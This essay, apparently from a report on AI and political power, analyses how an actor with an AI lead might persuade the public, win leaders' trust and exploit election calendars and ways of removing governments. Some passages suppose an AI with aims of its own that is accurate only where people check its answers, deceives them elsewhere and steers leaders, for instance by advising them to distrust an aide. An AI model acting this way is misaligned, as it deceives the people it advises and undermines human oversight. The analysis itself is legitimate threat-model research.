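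Effects on actions can fade too. In the fourth experiment with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers increased it by 7 pence. When the participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

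### The time needed to hold an electorate

Someone who wants to keep public opinion shifted until a vote would have to repeat the conversations. For example, 130 million people, about half of American adults, might each have a 14-minute conversation every month for the 12 months before a vote. If each conversation restored the full shift of 12.9 points, and 36–42% of the shift survived each month, it would fall to about 5 points before the next conversation.

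| Plan | Time per person | Time for 130 million people | Shift at the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation, 10 months before | 14 minutes | 30 million hours | About 2 points |
| One conversation, just before | 14 minutes | 30 million hours | About 13 points |
| One conversation a month for 12 months | 2.8 hours | 364 million hours | 5–13 points, depending on the date of the last one |

Monthly conversations make sense only for someone who needs public support throughout the year, for example to put pressure on a parliament. For a single vote, it is far cheaper to wait until the last few days. The calculation may be too pessimistic if the effects of repeated conversations add up. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues note in *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025) that researchers and pundits have generally assumed that the effects of partisan media add up in this way. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it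 to future research to test whether the same is true of AI conversations.

Getting people to take part is much harder than paying for the computing power. Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents per conversation for computing, so one round with 130 million people would cost 6.5 million dollars at that price. But when they advertised through Meta, Facebook's parent company, and offered a dollar for a chat, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If the same share of 130 million people responded and each moved by 12.9 points, average opinion would shift by only about 0.1 points. Chen and colleagues think even this response may be unusually high, because people knew that a university was behind the advertisement.

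Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that some digital content reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but hardly any is tens of times more persuasive. By this reasoning, a campaign gains more from a larger audience than from a better argument.

A leading AI company may already have that audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so the company would not need to advertise for conversations. The low response to the Meta advertisement is therefore better evidence about an outside campaign than about the owner of a popular chatbot. The company would still have to steer people who came for help with other things into 15 minutes of political conversation, month after month, without losing their trust.

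### Rivals with the same systems

Participants in the experiments with expert persuaders heard only one side. In a real campaign, a rival can use AI to argue back. If the rival uses an equally persuasive AI a month later, about 5 of the first side's 13 points remain when the rival moves opinion 13 points the other way, so the net shift is about 8 points in the rival's favour. Rapid fading favours whoever speaks last. If both sides speak just before the vote, their effects should roughly cancel.

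The effects of chatbots arguing for opposite sides may not cancel exactly. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on two issues and found that they were much more persuasive when they argued for a policy than against it. Arguing for the policy always meant taking the Democratic side, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The models also outperformed campaign advertisements, which had been as persuasive as the chatbots in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

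A lead in AI may also not bring much of a lead in persuasion. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. They also used a second model to pick the most persuasive replies from a small model that anyone can download. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, as high as that of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. These results suggest that a rival could lag well behind in AI and still persuade people nearly as well, but they come from models available by May 2025, and a far more capable AI might find methods that nobody has tested.

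*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models how rival elites would use cheap persuasion. An elite gains *H* from enacting its preferred policy but needs majority support to do so. Shifting a share *x* of the public costs *c(x)*, which rises faster than *x*. In the last round, the largest shift worth paying for is Δ, where *c*(Δ) = *H*. An elite that opposes a policy therefore won't try to overturn it if public support exceeds ½ + Δ.

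Suppose, with invented numbers, that *H* is 1 and *c(x)* is 100*x*². Then Δ is 0.1, and a policy with more than 60% support is safe. If AI cuts the cost of persuasion to a quarter, Δ doubles to 0.2 and the policy needs more than 70%. Kunievsky finds that competing elites therefore have a reason to push opinion into "semi-lock" regions, where reversing it would be expensive for a rival. But the model assumes that opinion doesn't move until someone pays to move it. If most of a shift fades within weeks, as in the experiments, an elite would have to keep paying to hold opinion there.

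The public may also learn to resist AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with 3,208 participants, in which a short general warning about AI persuasion gave some protection. But in *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. Warnings may work better on political opinions than on conspiracy beliefs, but so far they seem a weaker defence than a rival with its own AI. A company that supplies both sides could remove the rival's AI as a defence, because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, it can decide which positions its models will argue for.

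## How quickly a new information source or adviser earns trust

The owner of a popular chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people, but those people may not believe what they read there about politics. "Trust" in a chatbot can mean several things. People use a chatbot when they open it for any purpose. They rely on an answer when it changes what they think or do about one matter. They trust the chatbot in general if they expect it to be right, or to act in their interest, most of the time. They delegate to it when they let it decide or act without checking the result.

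People can use an AI without relying on its answers or delegating decisions to it. Fortune (2024) described a business owner in Alabama who used ChatGPT almost daily to draft marketing emails but would never trust a chatbot with questions about the presidential election. This matters for political influence because an AI could change a vote if the voter relied on a few of its answers, but it could run a ministry only if officials delegated decisions to it.

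### Use has grown faster than trust

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, has surveyed AI use in the same six countries for three years: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (ECO, 2026) and *El uso de la IA para acceder a las noticias está creciendo* (Santamato, 2026) reported the latest results, from interviews in August and September 2026.

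| Share of people in the six countries | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI every week | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Use it every day | 7% | 16% | 28% |
| Use it to find information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Use it to get news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

Weekly use of AI almost tripled in two years. Over the same period, the share of people comfortable with news made entirely by AI stayed between 12% and 14%, while the share comfortable with news made entirely by journalists rose from 58% to 64%. Felix Simon, one of the researchers, thinks people turn to AI for information mainly because it is easy, and less because they trust it, according to Son Dakika's *Reuters Enstitüsü raporunda Türkiye'de habere güven yüzde 28'e geriledi* (2026). Far fewer people delegate tasks to AI than use it. Santamato put the share who use AI agents, which carry out tasks for them, at 14%.

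The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report asked people directly whether they trust news from chatbots, which is slightly different from being comfortable with AI-written news. According to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 20% do, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news is 44% among people who use chatbots and 17% among those who don't. Only 1% of people call AI their main source of news.

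People who already trusted chatbots may have been more likely to start using them, so the link between trust and use doesn't show that using chatbots leads people to trust them after a year or two. The institute found that this link is closer for chatbots than for social media, probably because people choose to ask a chatbot for news but come across it on social media by accident. That fits the idea that trust comes first, at least in part. In Britain, only 6% trust chatbots' answers, and the share who use them for news stayed at 4% over the past year, as Press Gazette reported.

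General trust in AI may fall even as use rises. Researchers at Melbourne Business School and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reported that 66% used AI fairly regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. Trust was lower than in a survey of 17 countries just before ChatGPT's release in 2022, according to IT-Online. The two surveys had different respondents, according to Melbourne Business School's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), so they can show a trend in the population but not whether any individual lost trust.

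AI is also both widely used and unpopular among American voters. In an NBC News poll of March 2026, summarised in Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), 56% of registered voters had used AI in the previous two months, and 57% thought its risks outweighed its benefits. Voters under 35 rated AI especially poorly, at a net minus 44, although the Reuters Institute surveys found that young people use it most. In NBC's exit poll for the November midterm elections, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it, NDTV Profit reported. A CBS News exit poll, described in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), also found a majority with this view. The change from 57% to two-thirds is only a rough sign of growing pessimism, because NBC asked different questions of different groups.

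Someone who expects AI to destroy jobs may still ask a chatbot to explain a ballot measure and believe the explanation. The exit polls are therefore weak evidence of whether voters would follow a chatbot's advice, but better evidence of how they might react to a politician who openly followed such advice. According to ECO, the public is optimistic about scientists and health workers using AI but pessimistic about governments, politicians and parties using it.

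Other surveys make chatbots look more trusted, mostly by comparing them with politicians. The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs regular international surveys about AI, found that 50% of about 1,058 people in 70 countries trusted their chatbot to act in their best interest, and that 38% thought AI would make better decisions for them than their government's representatives. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) cites the same project for a figure of 58% trusting chatbots, against 28% for elected officials. But the project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes the 58% as people who trust chatbots more than their representatives, which is a different claim. The survey of 1,058 people also averaged about 15 people per country, too few to say much about any one country.

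Even so, the direction of the result is plausible, and *A global snapshot of trust and AI* found the same preference for AI decisions across three rounds of the survey in 2025. If citizens have very little trust in a minister, an AI can compete for their confidence without being highly trusted. Respondents did not extend their trust to the companies that build the chatbots, so a company that visibly used its chatbot for politics might lose much of this advantage.

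### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists usually measure reliance on advice with what they call a judge-advisor experiment. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, describes the standard procedure. A participant makes an initial judgment, receives advice and then makes a final judgment. When the judgments are numbers, the weight of advice is the share of the distance between the initial judgment and the advice that the participant covers:

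weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) / (advice − initial judgment)

Suppose an official expects a reform to cost 40 billion dollars, an adviser estimates 60 billion, and the official settles on 51 billion. The official has moved 11 billion of the 20 billion dollar gap towards the adviser's estimate, so the weight on the advice is 0.55. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely.

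*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) applied this idea to forecasts made with different kinds of help. A statistical model fitted to all the forecasts gave the following weights.

| Source of the advice | Weight | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A company's AI system | 0.65 | 0.42–0.79 |
| A personal AI assistant | 0.55 | 0.36–0.70 |
| A human expert | 0.55 | 0.37–0.71 |

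The intervals overlap too much for the experiment to show whether people rely more on one source than another. The size of the weights also depends on the method. When the researchers calculated the ratio in the formula directly and left out cases where the advice was very close to the first forecast, the weights were 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the human expert. On either measure, people moved about as far towards an AI as towards an expert, and they kept a good part of their own opinion. When they saw recommendations from both AI systems, they still gave about a third of the weight to their first forecast.

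So an AI may not need years to gain as much influence as a human expert over a single estimate. It is less clear whether people rely on AI in the same way when deciding what to do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a charitable donation with an AI, another person or nobody. Participants judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but also more sycophantic. The AIs offered more facts and gave reasons for their recommendations more often. Donations did not differ between the three groups.

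This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment in which AI increased donations to Save the Children. But the AI in that experiment was trying to raise money, whereas an adviser helps people with their own decision, and a sycophantic adviser will probably encourage whatever they already meant to do. High ratings for trustworthiness are therefore a poor guide to how much an adviser can change someone's decision.

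### Seeing the adviser make mistakes

Two well-known lines of research seem to contradict each other about whether people rely on machines too little or too much. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore gave people identical advice and varied only its stated source. People gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

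The experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. Dietvorst and his co-authors showed people the model's mistakes, while participants in the main experiments by Logg and her co-authors saw no record of the algorithm's performance. Dietvorst's participants also had to rely entirely on either the model's forecasts or their own, whereas Logg's could keep some control by adjusting their estimates partly toward the algorithm's. Logg and her co-authors also found that people preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate rather than a stranger's. People may therefore rely readily on an unfamiliar AI at first, then rely on it less after seeing it make a mistake, especially if they have delegated the whole decision.

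People can withdraw their trust only if they find out that the adviser was wrong. In the first three experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted to an AI assistant's reliability over several rounds of conversation only if they learned the right answers. The final difference in trust between more and less reliable assistants could mean that a good record raised trust, that a bad record lowered it, or both. A fourth experiment, designed partly to separate these possibilities, compared an adviser with a good record to one the participant had just met.

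Voters may not notice when a chatbot misleads them about politics, because few people check. They would discover an error in a bus timetable within the hour, but might never learn that an account of a tax bill was misleading. People who rely on an AI for political information from their first use could therefore keep relying on it for a long time, even if it misleads them.

Bayes' rule gives the amount of feedback a careful person would need before trusting an adviser. Suppose a user initially thinks the adviser is equally likely to be good or mediocre. A good adviser is right with probability *g* and a mediocre one with probability *m*. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the adviser is good by *g/m*, and each error multiplies them by (1 − *g*)/(1 − *m*). The user trusts the adviser once the odds reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95%.

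| Accuracy of a good and a mediocre adviser | Correct answers in a row needed | Correct answers that one error cancels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 8 | 3.4 |
| 99% and 90% | 31 | 24 |
| 99.9% and 99% | 326 | 254 |

An error lowers trust in an adviser more than a success raises it, even among people who don't dislike machines. The loss grows with the standard the adviser has to meet. An error by an AI that was supposed to be right 60% of the time would surprise nobody, but people set a higher standard when they want to delegate something important, so errors do the most damage there.

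The time each test in the table takes depends on how often answers can be checked. An official who can check ten answers a day would need one day for the easiest test, four days for the next and about a month for the hardest. A leader who learns the result of one major decision a month would need eight months, more than two and a half years, and 27 years for the same three tests. A more capable AI can answer faster, but it can't make the results of a decision arrive sooner. It might shorten the wait by making many small predictions that can be checked within days, or by advising on past decisions whose results are known, provided it had not learned those results in training.

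All of this assumes that the adviser is equally reliable on every kind of question. An AI with aims of its own could be accurate wherever people check its answers and mislead them only on questions they can't check. A perfect record on budgets and briefings would then be very weak evidence that its advice on whether to trust the AI company is reliable.

### Advisers to leaders

Survey averages are of limited use for predicting what a president will do. An AI seeking influence over a government may need the trust of only a few people, and they have staff to check its advice and rivals who would like to expose a mistake.

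Human advisers have gained leaders' trust at very different speeds. The physicist Frederick Lindemann met Winston Churchill in 1921 and had known him for almost two decades when Churchill became prime minister and made him one of his closest wartime advisers. Richard Nixon barely knew Henry Kissinger when he chose him as national security adviser in late 1968, but within three years he had sent him to Beijing in secret to prepare the American opening to China. Kissinger's long reputation as a foreign policy expert had already given Nixon some basis for trusting him. Two famous successes can't show how long an adviser typically takes to earn trust, and they leave out people who never gained access to a leader.

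An AI gains access to leaders more easily, because they already carry it on their phones. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he quite often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, for example by asking what others had done. He drew criticism at home, though his office said that he did not share sensitive information. ChatGPT was less than three years old, so a head of government had come to consult such a product regularly within that time, although he was still far from delegating decisions to it.

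Albania seems to have gone further. In September 2025 its government named a chatbot, Diella, as a minister, which Project Liberty called the world's first AI minister. Prime Minister Edi Rama put it in charge of public procurement and presented it as a way to end corruption in tenders. Diella had started work only eight months earlier, in January, as an assistant on the government's website for public services. The title is weak evidence of trust in the AI's judgment. Rama could grant it in a day because he kept the power to take it away, and humans still had to build the procurement system and answer for it.

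People who study AI risk disagree about how much influence AI advisers could gain. One view is that they would be in much the same position as today's technical experts. Human experts often exaggerate threats from their own field or have political biases, and politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, but democracies have survived this. On this view, the danger begins only when events become too complicated for leaders to follow, even with help from advisers who argue against one another, and leaders have to defer to the advisers.

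The opposing view is that an AI would do several jobs now done by different people. It might write the briefing, summarise the meeting, sort the messages and then advise on the decision. A private secretary or a sceptical colleague can challenge a human expert who exaggerates, but this AI would influence what the leader heard from both. The same model could also advise many leaders at once, which no human expert can. It might not need to be exceptionally persuasive, because leaders would defer to it after it had been useful and right so often. It could then do serious damage through a series of small recommendations, such as advising a leader to distrust a particular aide.

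The second view identifies a real difference, but it depends on leaders handing over most of their reading and thinking to a single system, and little public evidence so far shows them doing that. A leader can ask a second model from another company, and ministries have reasons to want their own people involved. In Logg and her co-authors' study, people who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Experienced politicians might also discount such advice.

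Competition could wear down this resistance if leaders who follow their AI's advice win more often than leaders who argue with it. AI companies would probably limit what their models say about the most sensitive subjects, such as whether AI itself is safe. These limits would reduce the influence of an AI with its own aims, but they would increase the company's influence over the leader.

### From weeks to years

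Different kinds of trust take such different lengths of time to form that no single figure would be useful. A person can come to rely on a single answer in one sitting, well before they have any record to judge the source by. It took a few years from ChatGPT's release for half the population to use AI regularly, and general trust in it has grown little, if at all, in that time. A leader could begin consulting a new adviser occasionally within days, and could delegate major decisions immediately if willing to do so without good grounds. Gaining good grounds would probably take years, because the results of major decisions come in slowly.

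Someone with a twelve-month lead in AI would therefore do best to seek influence that requires people only to rely on AI, not to trust it, or to find the occasional leader who trusts too easily, rather than wait for the public to become comfortable with AI. The lead might help in one way, since a model that is noticeably better than its rivals makes fewer visible errors that could undermine trust.

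People can lose trust much faster than they gain it, though this doesn't always change their behaviour. One exposed deception could end a leader's reliance on an AI in a day, and because the same model serves everyone, other governments might drop it too. The public reacted more slowly in 2026. NDTV Profit reported that Americans' concerns about AI grew during the year, amid opposition to data centres and a series of AI-enabled hacks. Yet weekly use of AI was higher than ever in the United States and the other five countries that the Reuters Institute has followed since 2024.

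## Election dates, terms of office and the formation of governments

A leader can take a new adviser's advice on any day, but voters can replace the leader only at an election. Fixed terms set the dates of those elections in advance. A US president serves four years and a member of the House of Representatives two. US senators serve staggered six-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election every two years. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on all 435 House seats but only 35 of the 100 Senate seats (Outlook India, *US Midterm Election Results 2026*, 2026). Democrats took the Senate because they already held 47 seats. A new party that won all 35 races would still have needed another election, two years later, to reach a majority.

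Winners may also have to wait to take office. A new US president waits about 11 weeks, while a British opposition leader who wins a majority normally becomes prime minister the next day. Until the handover, the loser keeps the powers of the office. Governor Abbott could end the freeze on Texas data-centre permits ten days after losing his election, because his successor doesn't take over until January.

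### The average wait for a vote

Suppose elections come every T months and an AI lead begins at a random moment. If *u* months of the current term have passed, the next vote is T − *u* months away. Every value of *u* between 0 and T is equally likely, so the average wait is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (T − u) du = T/2

If elections are held every *T* months, the average wait for the next one is *T*/2, which is 24 months for a four-year term and 12 months for the US House. If the winner takes office *g* months after the vote, the average wait for a change of government is *T*/2 + *g*.

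For someone with a short lead, the chance that an election falls within it matters more than the average wait for one. If the lead lasts L months and the term lasts T months, with L shorter than T, that chance is L/T, or 25% for a 12-month lead and a four-year term. But the holder of the lead needs *c* months to campaign, and the winner, who takes office *g* months after the vote, must do so before the lead ends. The vote must therefore fall between month *c* and month L − *g*, which has probability (L − *g* − *c*)/T. With three months of campaigning and two and a half months between the vote and taking office, the chance drops to 6.5/48, or about 14%.

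Where governments can call early elections, terms vary in length. A random moment is more likely to fall in a long term than a short one, so the average wait for the next election is longer than half the average term. The last three completed British terms lasted about 25, 30 and 55 months. Half their average is 18.3 months, but the average wait from a random moment in those years was 20.7 months.

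Someone willing to gain influence in any of several countries could have a shorter wait. If *n* countries have terms of length T and unrelated election dates, the average wait for the first election among them is T/(*n* + 1), so with four countries and five-year terms it is one year. The next French presidential election, for example, is due in spring 2027. But few countries have large armies or make advanced chips, so the next election may well be in a country that has little of what that person wants.

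### The American and British calendars from December 2026

As of 4 December 2026, the next US presidential election is 23 months away, on 7 November 2028, and the inauguration is more than 25 months away, on 20 January 2029. The Congress elected in November will sit from 3 January 2027 until 3 January 2029. A twelve-month lead that began now would include no regular federal elections, only special elections to fill any vacant seats.

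Congress could move the presidential election earlier by changing a statute, but the Constitution sets the end of the president's term, so a newly elected president could not take office before January 2029 without a constitutional amendment. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) pointed out that President Trump also keeps his veto, so voters who wanted quick policy changes may be disappointed. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that well-funded pro-AI groups struggled to turn spending into victories. These groups must also wait two years to try again.

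A British Parliament can last at most five years and has no minimum term. The Institute for Government's *Calling a general election* gives 15 August 2029 as the latest date for the next election, 32 months from now. The prime minister can ask the King to dissolve Parliament at any time, and polling day comes 25 working days after the dissolution. If Parliament were dissolved on 4 December, the country would vote in mid-January. The new Parliament would probably meet soon afterwards. Since 1922, the first meeting has come 5 to 34 days after the election, according to the Hansard Society.

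A British prime minister can therefore shorten the wait from 32 months to about six weeks, which no one person could do in the United States. But a prime minister may be hard to persuade. Research cited by the Institute for Government found that prime ministers who choose the date gain an average bonus of 6% in vote share and 12% in seats. They gain it by waiting until they look likely to win, so a prime minister who is behind in the polls has good reason to refuse an early election.

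### Ways round the calendar

Rishi Sunak called an early election in 2024 when his party was well behind in the polls, though he could have waited until December. He announced it on 22 May, the King dissolved Parliament on 30 May and the country voted on 4 July, according to the Institute for Government's *General election 2024*. Sunak lost the election, which took 43 days from announcement to vote.

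Members of parliament can also force a government out by a vote of no confidence. In Britain, a government that loses such a vote should by convention resign or call an election. Spain and several other countries use a constructive vote, in which members remove the government and choose its successor in the same procedure (Bromo, 2026, *The Duration of Caretaker Periods and the Formation of Parliamentary Governments*). Spain's constitution requires at least five days between the motion and the vote. On 25 May 2018, the day after a court ruling on corruption in the governing People's Party, the Socialists filed a motion against Prime Minister Mariano Rajoy. It passed on 1 June, and the Socialist leader, Pedro Sánchez, took office the next day, although his party held fewer than a quarter of the seats.

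A governing party can change its leader and stay in power, as Labour did in Britain in 2026 after doing very badly in the May local elections. Andy Burnham, the mayor of Greater Manchester, could not become prime minister without a seat in Parliament, so Josh Simons, the Labour member for Makerfield, gave up his on 14 May. This led to a by-election, which fills a single vacant seat. By law, a by-election takes place 21 to 27 working days after Parliament issues the order for it, according to the Institute for Government's *By-elections*. UK Parliament's *By-election for the constituency of Makerfield on 18 June 2026* dates the order to 19 May, so the vote on 18 June came after 21 working days, the legal minimum.

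Burnham could now challenge Keir Starmer if 81 Labour MPs, a fifth of the total, backed him, according to OPB's *Labour's Burnham wins special election* (2026). Starmer resigned on 22 June. Nominations opened on 9 July, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Keir Starmer has resigned* (2026). Burnham won the support of 379 of the party's 403 MPs, and no rival stood. AP's *Andy Burnham is declared leader of Britain's Labour Party* (2026) reported on 17 July that he would take office on 20 July. Britain had a new prime minister 67 days after Simons stood down, without a general election. British law sets no minimum time for this, so the party could have moved faster by changing its timetable.

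Recall lets voters remove a representative before the term ends. British voters can use it only if their member of Parliament has received a prison sentence, a long enough suspension from the Commons or a conviction for false expenses claims. A court or the Commons therefore has to act first, and public support alone can't start the process. A petition then stays open for six weeks, and if 10% of the constituency's voters sign, the seat becomes vacant. Including the by-election that follows, the process takes at least ten weeks. The Commons suspended Margaret Ferrier on 6 June 2023 for breaking Covid rules, and voters chose her successor on 5 October.

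California has no such condition. In March 2003, opponents of Governor Gray Davis began collecting signatures for his recall, and the state certified the petition on 23 July. The state constitution required an election 60 to 80 days later. The actor Arnold Schwarzenegger announced his candidacy on 6 August, won on 7 October and took office on 17 November. His campaign lasted two months, and nearly eight months passed between the start of signature collection and his taking office.

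Removing a president usually takes agreement among more people. In South Korea, two-thirds of the National Assembly must vote to impeach, and the Constitutional Court must then uphold the charge. The court has up to 180 days to rule, with no minimum. If it removes the president, an election must be held within 60 days, with at least 50 days' notice. The Assembly impeached Park Geun-hye on 9 December 2016, the court removed her on 10 March 2017 and her successor won the election on 9 May. The same steps took 171 days for Yoon Suk Yeol, whom the Assembly impeached in December 2024 after he declared martial law. In the United States, the Senate has never removed a president. If it did, the vice president would take over, and voters would have no say until the next scheduled election.

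| Route | Who must agree | Shortest legal time | Case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early dissolution | Prime minister, then voters | 25 working days from dissolution to vote | UK, 2024 | 43 days from announcement to vote |
| Constructive no-confidence vote | Majority of parliament | 5 days from motion to vote | Spain, 2018 | 8 days from motion to new prime minister |
| New leader of governing party | The party's members of parliament, sometimes its wider membership | None; party rules apply | UK, 2026 | 28 days from resignation to new prime minister |
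| By-election | One member who leaves, then local voters | 21 working days from order to vote | Makerfield, 2026 | 35 days from vacancy to vote |
| Recall of a British MP | Court or Commons, then local voters | About 10 weeks | Rutherglen and Hamilton West, 2023 | 121 days from suspension to vote |
| Removal of a president | Two-thirds of the Assembly, the court, then voters | About 50 days after removal | South Korea, 2016–17 | 151 days from impeachment to vote |

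All six would fit within a twelve-month lead, so the electoral calendar is a weaker obstacle than the T/2 calculation suggests. The two fastest ways to change a prime minister depend only on members of parliament. This helps someone who can influence a few hundred politicians, but the best evidence on AI persuasion comes from conversations with members of the public, whose careers did not depend on what they decided.

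The times in the table also cover only the last part of each case. Starmer's approval had been falling for much of his two years in office before his party turned on him. Sánchez's motion depended on a corruption case that had been in the courts for years. An AI might help a challenger recognise when a leader is weak and prepare for that moment, but most of the delay before each of these removals was the time the leader took to become weak.

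### Forming a coalition

When no party wins a majority in an election, negotiations over who will govern usually cause another delay. *Pre-electoral coalitions, familiarity, and delays in government formation*, a study of 17 West European democracies since 1945, reports that forming a government took about a month on average between the early 1970s and the mid-1990s, and about two months between the late 1990s and the late 2010s. The average since the war is about three months in Belgium and the Netherlands and two in Austria, while Greece, France and Britain normally need less than a week.

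Belgium took 541 days to form a government after its June 2010 election. The Netherlands took 299 days in 2021–22, and the new government had the same four parties as the previous one. These are extremes, since fewer than 5% of the governments took more than three months to form. The latest Dutch government also took more than three months. The country voted on 29 October 2025, and three parties reached an agreement at the end of January, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *House and new cabinet debate government's statement of policy* (2026). The cabinet took office on 23 February, 117 days after the vote (Newsday, 2026).

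Bromo measures the whole "caretaker period", in which a country has no government that parliament both supports and has the power to dismiss. This period can begin before the election, when a prime minister resigns or the head of state dissolves parliament. By this measure the Belgian case lasted 593 days, because the prime minister had resigned in April 2010. Bromo's data cover 917 caretaker periods in 34 democracies between 1945 and 2020. They lasted 60 days on average, but periods with an election differed greatly in length from those without one.

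| What began the caretaker period | Average length, days |
|---|---|
| Resignation, with no election | 15 |
| Regular election alone | 54 |
| Dissolution, then election | 98 |
| Resignation, then dissolution and election | 153 |

Forming a government takes longer after an election than after a mid-term resignation, partly because the period measured can include the time needed to hold the vote. When a regular election follows no earlier resignation or dissolution, the period starts on polling day, yet parties still took 54 days on average, more than three times as long as after a mid-term resignation. Bromo attributes much of this to uncertainty. After an election, parties have new members and new programmes, and they know less about what the others will accept.

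The number of parties also matters. Political scientists give larger parties more weight by using the effective number of parties, N = 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is each party's share of the seats. Three parties with 50%, 30% and 20% give an N of 2.6, while six equal parties give 6. In Bromo's main model, each additional effective party makes a caretaker period about 10% longer, other things equal, so going from three to six would lengthen it by about a third (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). A rule that parliament must vote for the new government after its appointment is associated with periods almost 50% longer than in countries without any such vote. An earlier study, *Bargaining Delays in the Government Formation Process*, found that complicated bargaining delays government formation only when uncertainty is also high. Bromo's results also suggest this, though less clearly.

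Parties may know what they want from each other and still fail to agree because they don't trust each other to keep the bargain. *Pre-electoral coalitions, familiarity, and delays in government formation* calls this a commitment problem and uses Sweden, where forming a government took 134 days in 2018–19, to show how hard it is to change partners. Four centre-right parties had campaigned as an alliance but did not win enough seats to govern. Two of them eventually let the Social Democrats stay in power, after months of weighing whether to break with their allies and support an opponent.

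AI could probably shorten some of this work by comparing thousands of possible deals and drafting the agreement overnight, and mediators might use it to find terms that the parties had overlooked. *Coalition Bargaining Duration in Multiparty Democracies* (2017), which examines 303 rounds of talks, proposes that rounds are shorter when the parties are ideologically close or care about different issues. Faster drafting wouldn't change either of those conditions. Parties also hide what they would accept, because revealing it weakens their position, and some delay on purpose to make the other side give way. The 15-day average for changes of government without an election suggests that bargaining can go quickly when parties already know and trust one another, but an AI introduced at the time of an election couldn't replace the trust built over years of working together.

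The old government normally stays on during a long coalition negotiation, and Bromo notes that the limits on what it may do are mostly convention. Belgium's caretaker government, for example, sent fighter aircraft to Libya in March 2011 with parliament's support. A slow negotiation would therefore give anyone with influence over the outgoing ministers more time to use it, and would delay anyone who had backed the winner.

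### Newcomers who won quickly

Despite these delays, several outsiders went from candidacy to national office in less than a year. Their cases are the best evidence that political power can change hands fast.

| | Silvio Berlusconi, Italy | Emmanuel Macron, France | Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| New party or movement | Forza Italia, launched January 1994 | En Marche, 6 April 2016 | Servant of the People, set up by spring 2018 |
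| Announced candidacy | 26 January 1994 | 16 November 2016 | 31 December 2018 |
| Won the election | 27–28 March 1994 | 23 April and 7 May 2017 | 31 March and 21 April 2019 |
| Took office | May 1994 | 14 May 2017 | 20 May 2019 |
| Parliamentary election after taking office | – | 11 and 18 June 2017 | 21 July 2019 |
| Candidacy to office | 3½ months | 6 months | Under 5 months |

Macron and Zelensky also won parliamentary majorities within months of taking office. Zelensky dissolved the old parliament as soon as he became president, and the new one met on 29 August 2019, eight months after he had announced his candidacy. A twelve-month lead would therefore have been long enough to gain both the presidency and the legislature of a country of more than 40 million people.

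Each of them announced when an election was already near, so the table leaves out the wait that T/2 measures. They also already had much of what they needed. Berlusconi owned Italy's three largest private television channels and had staff preparing the party in 1993. Macron had been economy minister for two years. Zelensky had starred since 2015 in a popular television series as a teacher who becomes president, and his party took the series' name. Their opponents were also weak. Corruption investigations had destroyed Italy's old governing parties, and a scandal badly damaged the early favourite in France. The holder of an AI lead might use it to replace some of that preparation, for example by planning a campaign or writing its material. Fame is harder to produce in a few weeks, so a holder in a hurry would do better to find a candidate who was already famous.

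Berlusconi also lost power quickly. Forza Italia won the most votes of any party, but only 21%, and he governed in coalition. One of his partners withdrew its support, and he resigned in December 1994, about seven months after taking office.

In Romania, a court stopped a sudden political rise before it led to office. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom polls had put in single figures, came first in the opening round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024, after a campaign largely on TikTok. The Constitutional Court annulled the round on 6 December, two days before the planned run-off, citing manipulation of voters and undeclared campaign funding. In March 2025 election officials barred him from the repeat vote, which Nicușor Dan won on 18 May. Critics at home and abroad disputed whether the evidence justified cancelling an election. The court ruled only 12 days after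 the first round, and a campaign that secretly used a far more capable AI would give other courts a similar reason to step in. This is one case, though, and many courts would lack the power or the will to do the same.

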